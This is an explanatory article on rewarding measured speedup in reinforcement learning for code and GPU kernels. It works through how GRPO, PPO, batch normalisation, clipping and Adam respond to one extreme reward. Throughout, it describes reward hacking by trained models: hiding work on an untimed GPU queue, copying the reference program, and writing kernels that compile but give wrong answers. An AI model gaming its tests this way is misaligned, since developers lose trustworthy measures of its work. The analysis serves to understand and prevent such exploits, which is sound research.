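# Extreme speedup rewards in reinforcement learning for faster code

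## How measured speed becomes a reward and then an update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For a language model that writes code, the action is a program, and the score is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. This method has improved correctness more than speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speedup that experts did. The obvious remedy is to time each correct program and reward speed as well.

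Most of the evidence on this kind of training comes from GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor and carry out the operations inside AI models, such as matrix multiplication. The next largest source is competitive programming, where problems come with tests and many human solutions to compare against.

### From a program to a ratio

A typical kernel task comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 250 AI workloads. The model receives a reference program, which serves as the baseline, and must write a faster replacement that produces the same outputs. The reference program is written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

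Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe how they evaluate each answer when training on such tasks. Their evaluation code first checks the format and looks for known cheats. It then compiles the kernel, runs it, and compares its outputs with the baseline's on random inputs. It times only the kernels that pass every step. Ouyang and colleagues use five inputs per task, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found five too few and use a thousand.

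Timing a program is difficult because it rarely takes the same time twice. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) train a model to improve the assembly code of C programs from programming competitions. They discard the first three runs of each program and average the next ten. Li and colleagues reserve a whole GPU for each measurement, run the baseline and the candidate in random order, and repeat for 30 minutes per candidate. Short programs are the hardest to time accurately. Chambon and colleagues found that the original tests in their competitive-programming data ran for 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could decide which of two solutions looked faster.

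The two times then give the speedup ratio:

$$s = \frac{T_{\text{base}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's running time and $T_{\text{new}}$ is the new program's. A ratio of 2 means the new program is twice as fast as the baseline, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

Wei and colleagues use the simplest reward, which is $s$ if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Baronio and colleagues give a correct kernel $0.3 + s$, so that even a slow one is rewarded for being correct. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, start from $1 + s$ and then compress the total into a bounded range. Training OpenAI's GPT-5 with this reward raised the share of kernels that were correct on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%.

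All these rewards have a correctness gate, which counts speed only if the program's outputs pass the tests. Without it, a program that returned immediately and computed nothing would earn the highest reward. *MusaCoder* (2026) adds further conditions to the gate, including a ban on handing the work back to PyTorch's routines. When Baronio and colleagues tried giving partial credit to kernels that merely compiled or ran, the model shifted towards kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers.

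A gate catches only the errors that its tests expose. Wei and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, so training has to rely on a finite set of tests. An exploit is a program that passes those tests and scores as fast without doing the intended work any faster.

The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports an aggregate speedup of 1.43 for GPT-5.5 under the usual protocol. The figure fell to 0.88, a slowdown, once the evaluation let PyTorch use a faster, lower-precision mode of arithmetic and added hidden tests. The drop came mostly from the faster PyTorch baseline, whose runtime is the ratio's numerator.

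### A lopsided scale

The speedup ratio is between 0 and 1 for any slowdown but has no upper limit for speedups. A program ten times faster than the baseline therefore scores 9 points more than one that matches it, while a program ten times slower scores only 0.9 points less. For a factor of a hundred, the differences are 99 and 0.99.

This distorts averages. Suppose a model's program runs ten times faster than the baseline on one task and ten times slower on another. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05, which looks like a large improvement. But if the model's programs become the reference instead, the old baseline also comes out 5.05 times faster. A computer-architecture text, *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, gives an example with the same result for two computers. The standard advice, which *How not to lie with statistics* gives for normalised benchmark results in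 general, is to use the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting that average back into a ratio. For 10 and 0.1 the geometric mean is 1, meaning no change overall.

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so if the reward is the raw speedup ratio, training maximises the arithmetic mean of the speedups, a measure that benchmark designers learned to distrust. The model can raise this mean by achieving very large speedups on a few samples, even if its code gets slower on many others.

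The scale also stretches as the measured time shrinks. Differentiating the ratio with respect to the new program's time gives

$$\frac{ds}{dT_{\text{new}}} = -\frac{T_{\text{base}}}{T_{\text{new}}^2}$$

so the value of one saved millisecond grows with the inverse square of the time that remains. Take a baseline of 10 milliseconds. Cutting the time from 10 to 9 raises the ratio from 1 to 1.11. Cutting it from 2 to 1 raises the ratio from 5 to 10. Going from 0.2 to 0.1, a saving of a tenth of a millisecond, adds 50. As the measured time approaches zero the reward grows without limit. An honest program has to read its inputs and write its outputs, which puts a floor under its running time. A faulty measurement has no such floor.

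Most reported speedups are small, but a few are far larger. Li and colleagues report a mean speedup of 3.12 across the KernelBench tasks, a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120. *RLPF* (2026), which covers more general code, reports very large gains on a few tasks and modest ones on many. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large values account for much of its mean or variance.

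### From a reward to an update

A language model writes a program one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Reinforcement learning calls this set of probabilities the policy. Policy-gradient methods change the model's weights so as to raise the probability of tokens that led to good results and lower the probability of tokens that led to bad ones. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

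$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the model writes token $y_t$ after the text so far, $x_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely, and dividing the sum by $N$ averages over the $N$ sampled tokens in the batch. The factor $\hat A_t$ is the advantage. Its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and its size scales the token's contribution to the update, so a token with an advantage of 10 contributes ten times as much as it would with an advantage of 1.

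To compute the advantage, the algorithm first subtracts an estimate of the model's expected reward from the actual reward. Updating on the reward directly would push up the probability of every correct program, including slow ones. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms in common use here, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, trains a separate network to predict the expected reward. This network is the critic. In the simplest case, where a program receives a single reward $R$ when it is finished and the algorithm does not discount later rewards, the advantage is

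$$\hat A_t = R - V(x_t)$$

where $V(x_t)$ is the critic's prediction from the text so far. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that arrive.

PPO's other ingredient is a limit on how much the algorithm gains by changing the policy on the strength of one batch. The algorithm maximises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

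The probability ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ that produced the sample. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. With that value, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.12 when the token's advantage is positive and decreases below 0.08 when it is negative.

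Clipping matters because PPO takes several steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other restraint. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes explicit that clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio $\rho_t$ further but does not bound the ratio itself. Clipping also does not change the advantage $\hat A_t$. On the first step after sampling, $\rho_t$ equals 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect and the advantage enters the update at full size.

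A critic is expensive. It is typically another network about as large as the model itself, and it has to predict a reward that arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without one. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same task, and their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ supply the comparison:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

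Every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$, which goes into PPO's clipped objective. The original method also adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, though Baronio and colleagues set it to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often draws far more samples per task than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others for the same task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per task, and Baronio and colleagues used 16.

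Subtracting the mean makes the advantage positive for answers that beat the group's average and negative for the rest. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a natural fit for running time, since the model learns to write better code than its other attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all tasks on one scale, so a task where genuine speedups run from 0.9 to 1.1 produces advantages about as large as a task where they run from 1 to 10. Together, the two operations are called group normalisation. Some systems skip the division and use a mean-centred advantage, which keeps the units of the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) build their method on that version in *Dr. Kernel*.

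At ordinary speedups, the choice between PPO and GRPO may not matter much. Wei and colleagues trained the same model with each algorithm, using the raw speedup ratio as the reward, and got average speedups of 1.46 with PPO and 1.44 with GRPO, a difference well within the margin of error. But three quarters of the PPO model's speedups were below about 1.64, so the comparison is little evidence of how either algorithm would perform with a ratio of 100.

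### An example group

A small invented case makes the formulas concrete. A model writes eight programs for one task whose baseline takes 10 milliseconds.

| Programs | Measured time (ms) | Speedup ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | none | none | 0 each |
| Honest, slightly slow | 11.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest, level with the baseline | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest, slightly fast | 9.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
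| Honest, faster | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Honest, fastest | 6.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Exploit | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

For instance, the exploit might send its work to a second GPU queue that the timer does not track, so the timer stops before the computation has finished. Li and colleagues found this trick in their own training runs.

Under a pass/fail reward, six programs in this group get 1 and two get 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO gives each failure an advantage of −1.73 and each passing program an advantage of 0.58. The exploit is therefore reinforced as strongly as the honest program that ran 1.6 times faster than the baseline and the one that ran slower, but no more strongly. The model would still learn to cheat as readily as it learns to write honest programs, and more readily if cheating is easier to write. If the reward is the speedup ratio instead, the exploit's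 reward is 62.5 times that of the best honest program in the group.

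## What one extreme speedup does to the advantages

An exploit's effect on the model depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, so an exploit with 62.5 times the reward of the best legitimate program does not necessarily have 62.5 times the effect. Group normalisation keeps the exploit's advantage small but nearly erases the differences between the legitimate programs in its group. A mean-centred advantage preserves those differences but lets one exploit outweigh all the other tasks in the batch. In PPO, the exploit also distorts the critic's value estimates, and the distortion lasts into later batches.

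### Under group normalisation

The rewards in the example group add up to 105.9 and average 13.24, far above any honest program's reward. Their standard deviation is 32.80, and nearly all of it comes from the exploit. The table shows GRPO's advantages for this group and for the same group with the exploit replaced by an honest program that runs 1.2 times as fast as the baseline.

| Program | Advantage with the exploit | Advantage with an honest 1.2 instead |
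|---|---|---|
| Each failure | −0.40 | −1.62 |
| 0.9 | −0.38 | +0.02 |
| 1.0 | −0.37 | +0.21 |
| 1.1 | −0.37 | +0.39 |
| 1.3 | −0.36 | +0.75 |
| 1.6 | −0.35 | +1.30 |
| Eighth program | +2.65 (exploit) | +0.57 (honest) |

The exploit's advantage is only about twice that of the best program in the group without the exploit, so GRPO does limit the effect of the ratio of 100. But the exploit also shrinks the gap in advantage between the 1.6 program and a failure from 2.92 to 0.05. The update therefore treats a correct program that beats the baseline by 60% almost the same as one that failed its tests, and makes both less likely.

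Subtracting the mean makes the good programs' advantages negative, and a ratio well below 100 is enough to cause this. The 1.6 program falls below the group's mean as soon as the eighth program's ratio passes 6.9. A genuine sevenfold speedup would have the same effect, although the model would at least be moving towards something worth learning.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so their effects on any opening tokens that all eight programs share cancel if the algorithm gives every answer the same weight. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that unequal weights prevent this cancellation. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a short answer with a positive advantage has extra influence on the shared opening. An exploit that skips the real work may well be short. After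 the shared opening, the update makes tokens found only in the exploit more likely and tokens found only in honest programs less likely.

### The square-root bound

An advantage of 2.65 is almost the largest that any program in a group of eight can get. This follows from two facts about group-normalised advantages. They sum to zero because the algorithm subtracts the mean, and their squares sum to $G$, the number of samples, because it divides by the standard deviation. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) prove the second fact as a lemma in *GOPO*. It holds for the population standard deviation, which averages the squared distances from the mean over all $G$ samples.

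Let one program have advantage $a$. The other $G-1$ advantages must then sum to $-a$. A set of numbers with a fixed sum has the smallest sum of squares when all the numbers are equal, so the squares of the others add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

$$G \;\ge\; a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \;=\; a^2\,\frac{G}{G-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

With eight samples, a program's advantage can be at most $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.646. It reaches this maximum exactly when all the other rewards are equal. A very large outlier comes close to this case because the differences between the other rewards become negligible beside it. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) show that as one reward in a group of $G$ samples grows, its advantage tends to $\sqrt{G-1}$, every other advantage tends to $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$,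 and the differences among the others tend to zero.

In the example group, an exploit measured at 20 would get an advantage of 2.636 and one measured at 10,000 would get 2.646, a difference of less than half a percent. GRPO therefore gives a model little incentive to make an exploit more extreme when only one sample in the group contains it. However, the larger exploit would shrink the gap in advantage between the 1.6 program and a failure from 0.25 to 0.0005.

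The bound rises with the number of samples, from 3.87 for the groups of 16 that Baronio and colleagues used to 7.94 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Implementations that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, have a slightly lower bound of $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or 2.47 for eight samples. The bound depends on the number of values used to compute the standard deviation, which may be larger than the number of answers. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents in groups of four attempts, for which this bound is 1.5, but measured advantages between 5 and 9. The software pooled every step of every attempt, up to 200 values, which raised the bound to about 14.

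If the exploit spreads to more samples, each copy gets a smaller advantage, but the copies' total advantage grows. With $k$ equally extreme exploits among $G$ samples, each has an advantage close to $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of eight, two exploits get about 1.73 each, or 3.46 in total, and four get about 1 each, or 4 in total. The advantage of each program without the exploit falls from about −0.38 with one exploit to −0.58 with two and −1 with four.

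Li and colleagues measured the loss of contrast on real training data but did not train a model on the result. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers scored by a reward model (a network trained to rate answers) and changed one score at a time by up to 16 standard deviations. The largest change increased the divisor 28-fold and reduced the contrast between the other answers to 3.5% of its original value. In the example group, the contrast between the honest programs falls to 1.7%.

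Subtracting the median, which a single outlier hardly moves, corrects the signs of the advantages but leaves the honest ones close to zero. The median of the example group is 1.05. Subtracting it and dividing by the root-mean-square distance from it gives the 1.6 program an advantage of +0.016, a failure −0.030 and the exploit +2.83. Li and colleagues prove that when an algorithm divides each reward's raw distance from the centre by one number for the whole group, either that number grows with the outlier and the honest differences vanish, or it stays small and the outlier's advantage grows without limit. Their method first applies a bounded function to the distances, and it kept 52% of the contrast in the same test.

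### Without the division

The mean-centred version of GRPO, often called Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the difference between these methods that changes the training objective. Without the division, the square-root bound no longer applies to a speedup reward. Raising one reward by $\Delta$ raises that program's advantage by $\Delta(G-1)/G$ and lowers every other advantage in the group by $\Delta/G$, however large $\Delta$ is.

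In the example group, the advantage is now +86.8 for the exploit, −11.6 for the program with a 1.6 speedup, and −13.2 for a failure. The table compares the two methods as the exploit's measured ratio grows.

| Exploit's ratio | Exploit, group-normalised | Exploit, mean-centred | 1.6 program, mean-centred | Failure, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +2.64 | +16.8 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| 100 | +2.65 | +86.8 | −11.6 | −13.2 |
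| 10,000 | +2.65 | +8,749 | −1,249 | −1,251 |

The mean-centred gap between the 1.6 program and a failure stays at 1.6 in every row. GRPO divides all eight advantages by the same 32.80, so both methods update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. The mean-centred update is therefore no better at telling the honest programs apart on this task. In both methods, the exploit accounts for seven eighths of the group's squared advantages.

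The difference matters because a batch contains many tasks. Suppose a batch has 128 tasks with eight samples each, and 127 groups look like the honest version of the example while one contains the exploit. With group normalisation, the squared advantages in each group add up to 8, so the group with the exploit contributes 1/128 of the batch total, or 0.8%. With mean-centred advantages, the squares add up to 2.4 in each honest group and 8,605 in the group with the exploit, which then contributes 97% of the total.

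The squared advantages determine how much random noise each group adds to the gradient. Choi and colleagues show that if the gradients of different programs are uncorrelated, the variance of the update is proportional to the average squared advantage. The mean-centred update for this batch would therefore depend mostly on which eight programs happened to be in one group. Group normalisation confines the exploit's damage to what the model learns from one task, whereas without it the damage can extend to all 128 tasks.

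### What happens to PPO's critic

PPO does not use a group mean, so the exploit does not distort the advantages of honest programs at first. Suppose the critic has learned to predict a reward of 0.89 for this task, the mean of the honest version of the group. When the exploit first appears, its advantage is 100 − 0.89, or +99.1. This is larger than the mean-centred +86.8 because the exploit has not yet raised the baseline. The program with a reward of 1.6 still gets an advantage of +0.71, and a failure gets −0.89.

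The critic then learns from the batch. Its average squared error on the eight samples has jumped from 0.30 to about 1,228, almost entirely because of the exploit. Each sample shifts the critic's prediction in proportion to its error, so the exploit has 139 times the effect of the 1.6 program. The single prediction that best fits these eight rewards is their mean, 13.24. If the critic learned to predict that value, a legitimate 1.6 program in the next batch would have an advantage of −11.6, even if no exploit appeared in that batch.

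GRPO computes a new mean for every group, so an exploit's reward affects the mean only in its own group. If the exploit raises the critic's prediction, that prediction comes down only as later rewards correct it. The critic is also one network for all tasks, so a jump in its prediction for one task can raise its predictions for similar ones. If its prediction for another task rises from 0.9 to 3, the advantages of all the legitimate programs for that task become negative too.

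Unlike a group mean, a critic predicts reward from the text written so far. If an exploit recurs often enough, the critic can learn to predict a high reward once the exploit's code appears, and go back to predicting ordinary rewards for programs without it. But by then the model has produced the exploit many times, and the tokens leading up to it have received large positive advantages.

Direct measurements of this damage in code training are lacking, but robotics has a close parallel. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated robots with PPO on a reward that included a penalty for squared speed. The penalty had no upper limit, so rare bursts of very fast movement produced extreme values. One experiment compared this uncapped penalty with a version that capped squared speed at 4.

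| Robot and reward | Critic's mean squared error | Longest stable hold (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendubot (two-link arm), uncapped | 26,500,000 | 0.018 |
| Pendubot, capped | 1,040 | 5.72 |
| Franka (seven-joint arm), uncapped | 1,090 | 0.008 |
| Franka, capped | 149 | 9.46 |

The fall in the critic's error is weak evidence by itself, since squared error shrinks with the square of the reward's range even if the critic has learned nothing more. The hold times are stronger evidence, because neither robot learned to hold its target position with the uncapped penalty, while both did with the cap. The numbers in the table come from a single random seed for each setting, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the robots' performance over five seeds. They attribute the improvement partly to rare high-speed samples having less influence on the critic. The parallel with code is imperfect,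 because the robots' extreme values were penalties and the robots received a reward at every time step. A robot that fails to stabilise also moves fast, so some of the extreme values were a result of failed learning as well as a cause of it. Removing the speed penalty altogether worked better than capping it.

### Normalising over a whole batch

PPO's raw advantages can be very large, and many implementations rescale them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common practice of subtracting the batch's mean advantage and dividing by its standard deviation. Some GRPO-style methods do the same with rewards. The square-root bound then applies to the batch instead of the group, so for 1,024 samples the limit is $\sqrt{1023}$, or about 32.

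In the batch of 128 tasks described above, this rule gives the exploit an advantage of +31.5. Without the exploit, a program scoring 1.6 would have an advantage of +1.30 and a failure −1.62. With it, they have +0.20 and −0.31. The gap between good and bad programs shrinks to about a sixth of its size in all 128 groups, including the 127 that don't contain the exploit. For PPO, these figures assume that the critic predicts roughly the same value everywhere and that the programs are about equally long.

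When the exploit's ratio is 100, the good programs keep positive advantages, even in the exploit's own group, because one such ratio barely changes the mean of 1,024 samples. Once the ratio passes about 730, the batch mean exceeds 1.6 and every honest program in the batch has a negative advantage. At a ratio of 10,000, the exploit has an advantage of +32.0, while all the honest programs and failures have advantages of about −0.03, so the model learns almost nothing from the other 127 tasks.

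Implementations that normalise each minibatch separately confine the damage to one minibatch. With four minibatches of 256, the limit is 16 and three quarters of the batch is unaffected. However, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, means and standard deviations from small minibatches are noisy.

In experiments with language models, normalising by group has worked better than normalising by batch, although none of the experiments used a reward like the speedup ratio. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained models on mathematics in batches of 128 problems, with eight answers to each. Training with group normalisation was more stable and ended with higher scores. With batch normalisation, it often collapsed when a few outliers dominated the advantages. The rewards were only 0 and 1, so an answer could be an outlier only if its reward was rare in the batch. If 10 of the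 1,024 answers in a batch are correct, batch normalisation gives each of them an advantage of about 10.

Liu and colleagues also found that batch normalisation recovered when they changed the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, which they describe as a larger scale. The normalisation formula cannot explain this, because replacing each reward $r$ by $2r-1$ doubles both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same. Something else in the training must have caused the recovery. The result is also little evidence about rewards that can reach 100, since it comes from rewards between −1 and 1.

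They also recommend taking the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the batch. This outperformed full group normalisation for pass/fail rewards on mathematics problems. It would be a poor choice for raw speedups, because dividing the whole batch by the same number doesn't change any task's share of the update. The exploit's task would keep the 97% share that it has with mean-centred advantages.

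*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference between group normalisation, minibatch normalisation and no normalisation. This is expected when rewards stay within a narrow range, because no sample's reward can then be far from the others in its group. The choice becomes important when one reward can be a hundred times another.

### What clipping and Adam leave unchanged

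Training code usually contains several other safeguards against large updates. These limit how far one batch can move the model, but they do little to reduce the exploit's influence on the direction of the update.

Clipping the probability ratio $\rho_t$ has no effect on the first step after sampling. On later steps with the same batch, it limits the damage by removing the exploit's tokens from the gradient once their probability has risen by 20%, whether their advantage is 0.5 or 86.8. But clipping doesn't correct the direction of the updates. They still make the exploit more likely, and under GRPO they also make the honest programs in its group less likely, because those programs have negative advantages. Clipping stops that decrease only once the probability of the honest programs' tokens has fallen by 20%.

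Clipping often has no effect. Fontana and colleagues note that GRPO-style training also works with a single step per batch, in which case the ratio stays at 1. They prove that with several steps per batch, the optimiser's momentum keeps moving the model past the clipping limit after the gradient there has become zero.

Gradient-norm clipping works on the whole gradient at once. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a chosen maximum $c$, the algorithm replaces it with

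$$g' = c\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Gradient clipping shrinks every part of the gradient by the same factor, so the direction stays the same but the honest tasks contribute less. In the batch of 128 tasks with mean-centred advantages, the exploit makes the gradient about 5.4 times as long as usual, if the gradients of different programs are uncorrelated. If the maximum allowed length equals the usual length, clipping divides the whole gradient by about 5.4, and the contribution of the 127 honest tasks falls to less than a fifth of its normal size. Without clipping, the exploit would have pushed the model further, but the honest tasks would have kept their full contribution.

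Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps a running average $m$ of the weight's gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and changes the weight in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying every reward by the same factor leaves the updates of AdamW, a common variant, unchanged, as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible and there is no penalty for drifting from a reference model. The factor multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ alike and cancels. This makes Adam indifferent to whether an average program earns 1 or 100. An exploit is a different case, since it multiplies one reward and leaves the others alone. The gradient that Adam receives already combines all the samples, and Adam cannot tell which part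 of it came from the exploit.

Adam limits the immediate step. With its default settings, $m$ takes a tenth of its value from the newest gradient, and $v$ takes a thousandth from that gradient's square. Suppose one batch produces an unclipped gradient 50 times the usual size on some weight. Then $m$ rises to about 5 times the usual gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ to 1.9 times, so the step is about 2.7 times as large as one from a steady run of ordinary gradients. This factor cannot go much above 3.2, however extreme the gradient.

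The exploit also affects later steps. Its part of $m$ shrinks by a tenth at each step, so it takes about 15 steps to fall below the size of an ordinary gradient, and until then the weight keeps drifting in the exploit's direction. The larger $v$ initially cuts the effect of ordinary gradients on this weight nearly in half, and the effect recovers slowly because the excess in $v$ takes almost 700 steps to halve. Clipping the gradient norm before updating $m$ and $v$ makes these after-effects much smaller, but it also shrinks what the honest tasks in that batch contribute, as described above.

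### Tasks with slow baselines

The raw speedup ratio distorts training even without cheating or measurement errors, because some tasks have slower baselines than others. In the honest version of the example group, the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the ratios go up to 1.6. If the baseline were instead an inefficient reference program that takes 100 milliseconds, the model's eight programs would run exactly as fast as before, but the ratios of the correct ones would be ten times as large, ranging from 9 to 16, while the failures would still get 0.

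With mean-centred advantages, the best program's advantage rises from +0.71 to +7.1 and a failure's falls from −0.89 to −8.9. The task's squared advantages become a hundred times as large, so it has as much weight in the batch as a hundred tasks with the faster baseline. Training then concentrates on tasks whose reference programs happened to be slow. The model also learns correctness unevenly, because a correct program gets a reward of about 12 on this task and about 1 on the others. PPO without batch normalisation has the same problem, and adding batch normalisation doesn't solve it, because dividing the whole batch by one number doesn't change the tasks' relative weights.

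Group normalisation removes differences in reward scale between tasks, because multiplying all the rewards in a group by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten and leaves the advantages unchanged. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes each task contribute the same variance to the update, whereas without the division each contributes according to the true scale of its rewards. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues also show that the variance of a task's rewards estimates how sharply the gradient changes there, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each task a suitable step size. They prove that this speeds up learning under some assumptions, and confirm the effect on synthetic tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

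The drawback is that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges differences caused only by timing error. Suppose a task has no room for improvement and all eight programs match the baseline exactly, but timing errors give two of them a ratio of 0.99, four 1.00 and two 1.01. The standard deviation is 0.007, so GRPO gives the two programs at 1.01 an advantage of +1.41, which is more than the 1.6 program received for a real speedup in the honest group. Mean-centred advantages would give the same two programs only +0.01.

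Wang observed the damage this can do to language-model agents carrying out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned a large reward for completing a task and a very small one for predicting what they would observe next. When all the attempts in a group failed, most of the remaining variation came from the small reward, and the division scaled it up to full size. The agents became nearly perfect at prediction and stopped completing tasks. Making the small reward ten times smaller made no difference, because the division cancelled the change. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

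*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports a milder version of the same result. Leaving out the division improved training when the rewards were noisy scores from a reward model, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. Together with the results of Ge and colleagues, this suggests that the division helps when the spread of rewards within a task reflects real differences in quality and hurts when the spread is mostly noise. Training for speed involves both cases. Tasks with room for large speedups need the division to keep them from dominating the batch, but on tasks where the baseline is already close to the best possible, it makes the model learn from timing errors.

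## The case for rewarding the raw speedup and repairing the measurement

An exploit measured at 100 distorts the update because the measurement is wrong. Suppose the exploit in the example group, which hides its work on a second GPU queue, really takes 8.3 milliseconds. A timer that waits for every queue would give it a ratio of 1.2, and GRPO would then give the 1.6 program an advantage of +1.30 instead of −0.35. Changing the reward formula cannot produce the same result, because any formula that rewards higher speedups more still gives a program measured at 100 at least as much reward as any program that doesn't exploit the timer. This is the main argument for keeping the raw speedup ratio as the reward and improving the tests and the timer instead.

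The raw ratio also keeps information that a bounded reward discards. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, whose entries are zero off the diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference program does the full multiplication, including the zeros. The model that Li and colleagues trained in *CUDA-L1* wrote a program that instead multiplies each row by a single number and runs 64 times faster. A reward capped at 3 would be the same for this program as for one that kept the original method and ran three times faster through careful tuning.

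How much more reward a speedup ratio of 64 should get than a ratio of 3 depends on how the code is used. At a ratio of 64, a GPU running nothing else does 64 times as much of this work per hour. The difference in time saved is smaller, since a ratio of 3 already saves 67% of the baseline's time and a ratio of 64 saves 98%. The case for treating the raw ratio as the goal is therefore strongest for programs that keep a machine busy all day, and weaker for one step in a longer computation.

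### Two reward formulas

Baronio and colleagues used the raw ratio with no upper limit, plus 0.3 for being correct. They settled on this weighting after trying others on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest version of their training, the model writes 16 kernels per task and GRPO normalises the 16 scores. In the main version, the model writes 16 chains of four attempts, and each attempt can use the test results of the earlier ones. An attempt's reward is its own score plus a discounted share of the scores that follow:

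$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{4} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, S_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. A failed first draft can earn credit for leading to a fast kernel, but credit for an exploit also passes back to earlier attempts. If the fourth attempt is an exploit measured at 100, it adds about 40 to the third attempt's reward, 16 to the second's and 6 to the first's, even if none of those three is an exploit. GRPO also normalises all 64 attempts for a task together, so the square-root bound on an advantage rises from 3.87 to 7.94.

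Baronio and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 new tasks, counting the best of 16 chains of eight attempts. Training raised the share of tasks with a correct kernel from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. Only 20% of the tasks had a kernel at least 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, so rewarding the raw ratio worked in a setting where large speedups were rare.

Baronio and colleagues had trouble with exploits at ordinary speedup ratios. A weaker model that they tried first often copied the PyTorch reference program, which gives a ratio of about 1. When the other 15 kernels in a group fail, that copy gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible and the same as it would get for a measured ratio of 1,000. They blame normalisation for reinforcing such copies disproportionately. They switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's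 functional operators. Capping the ratio would have made no difference, which is a good argument for repairing the checks first.

Liu and colleagues, in *Dr. Kernel*, use a similar sum, but they limit the ratio to 3. Their final reward is

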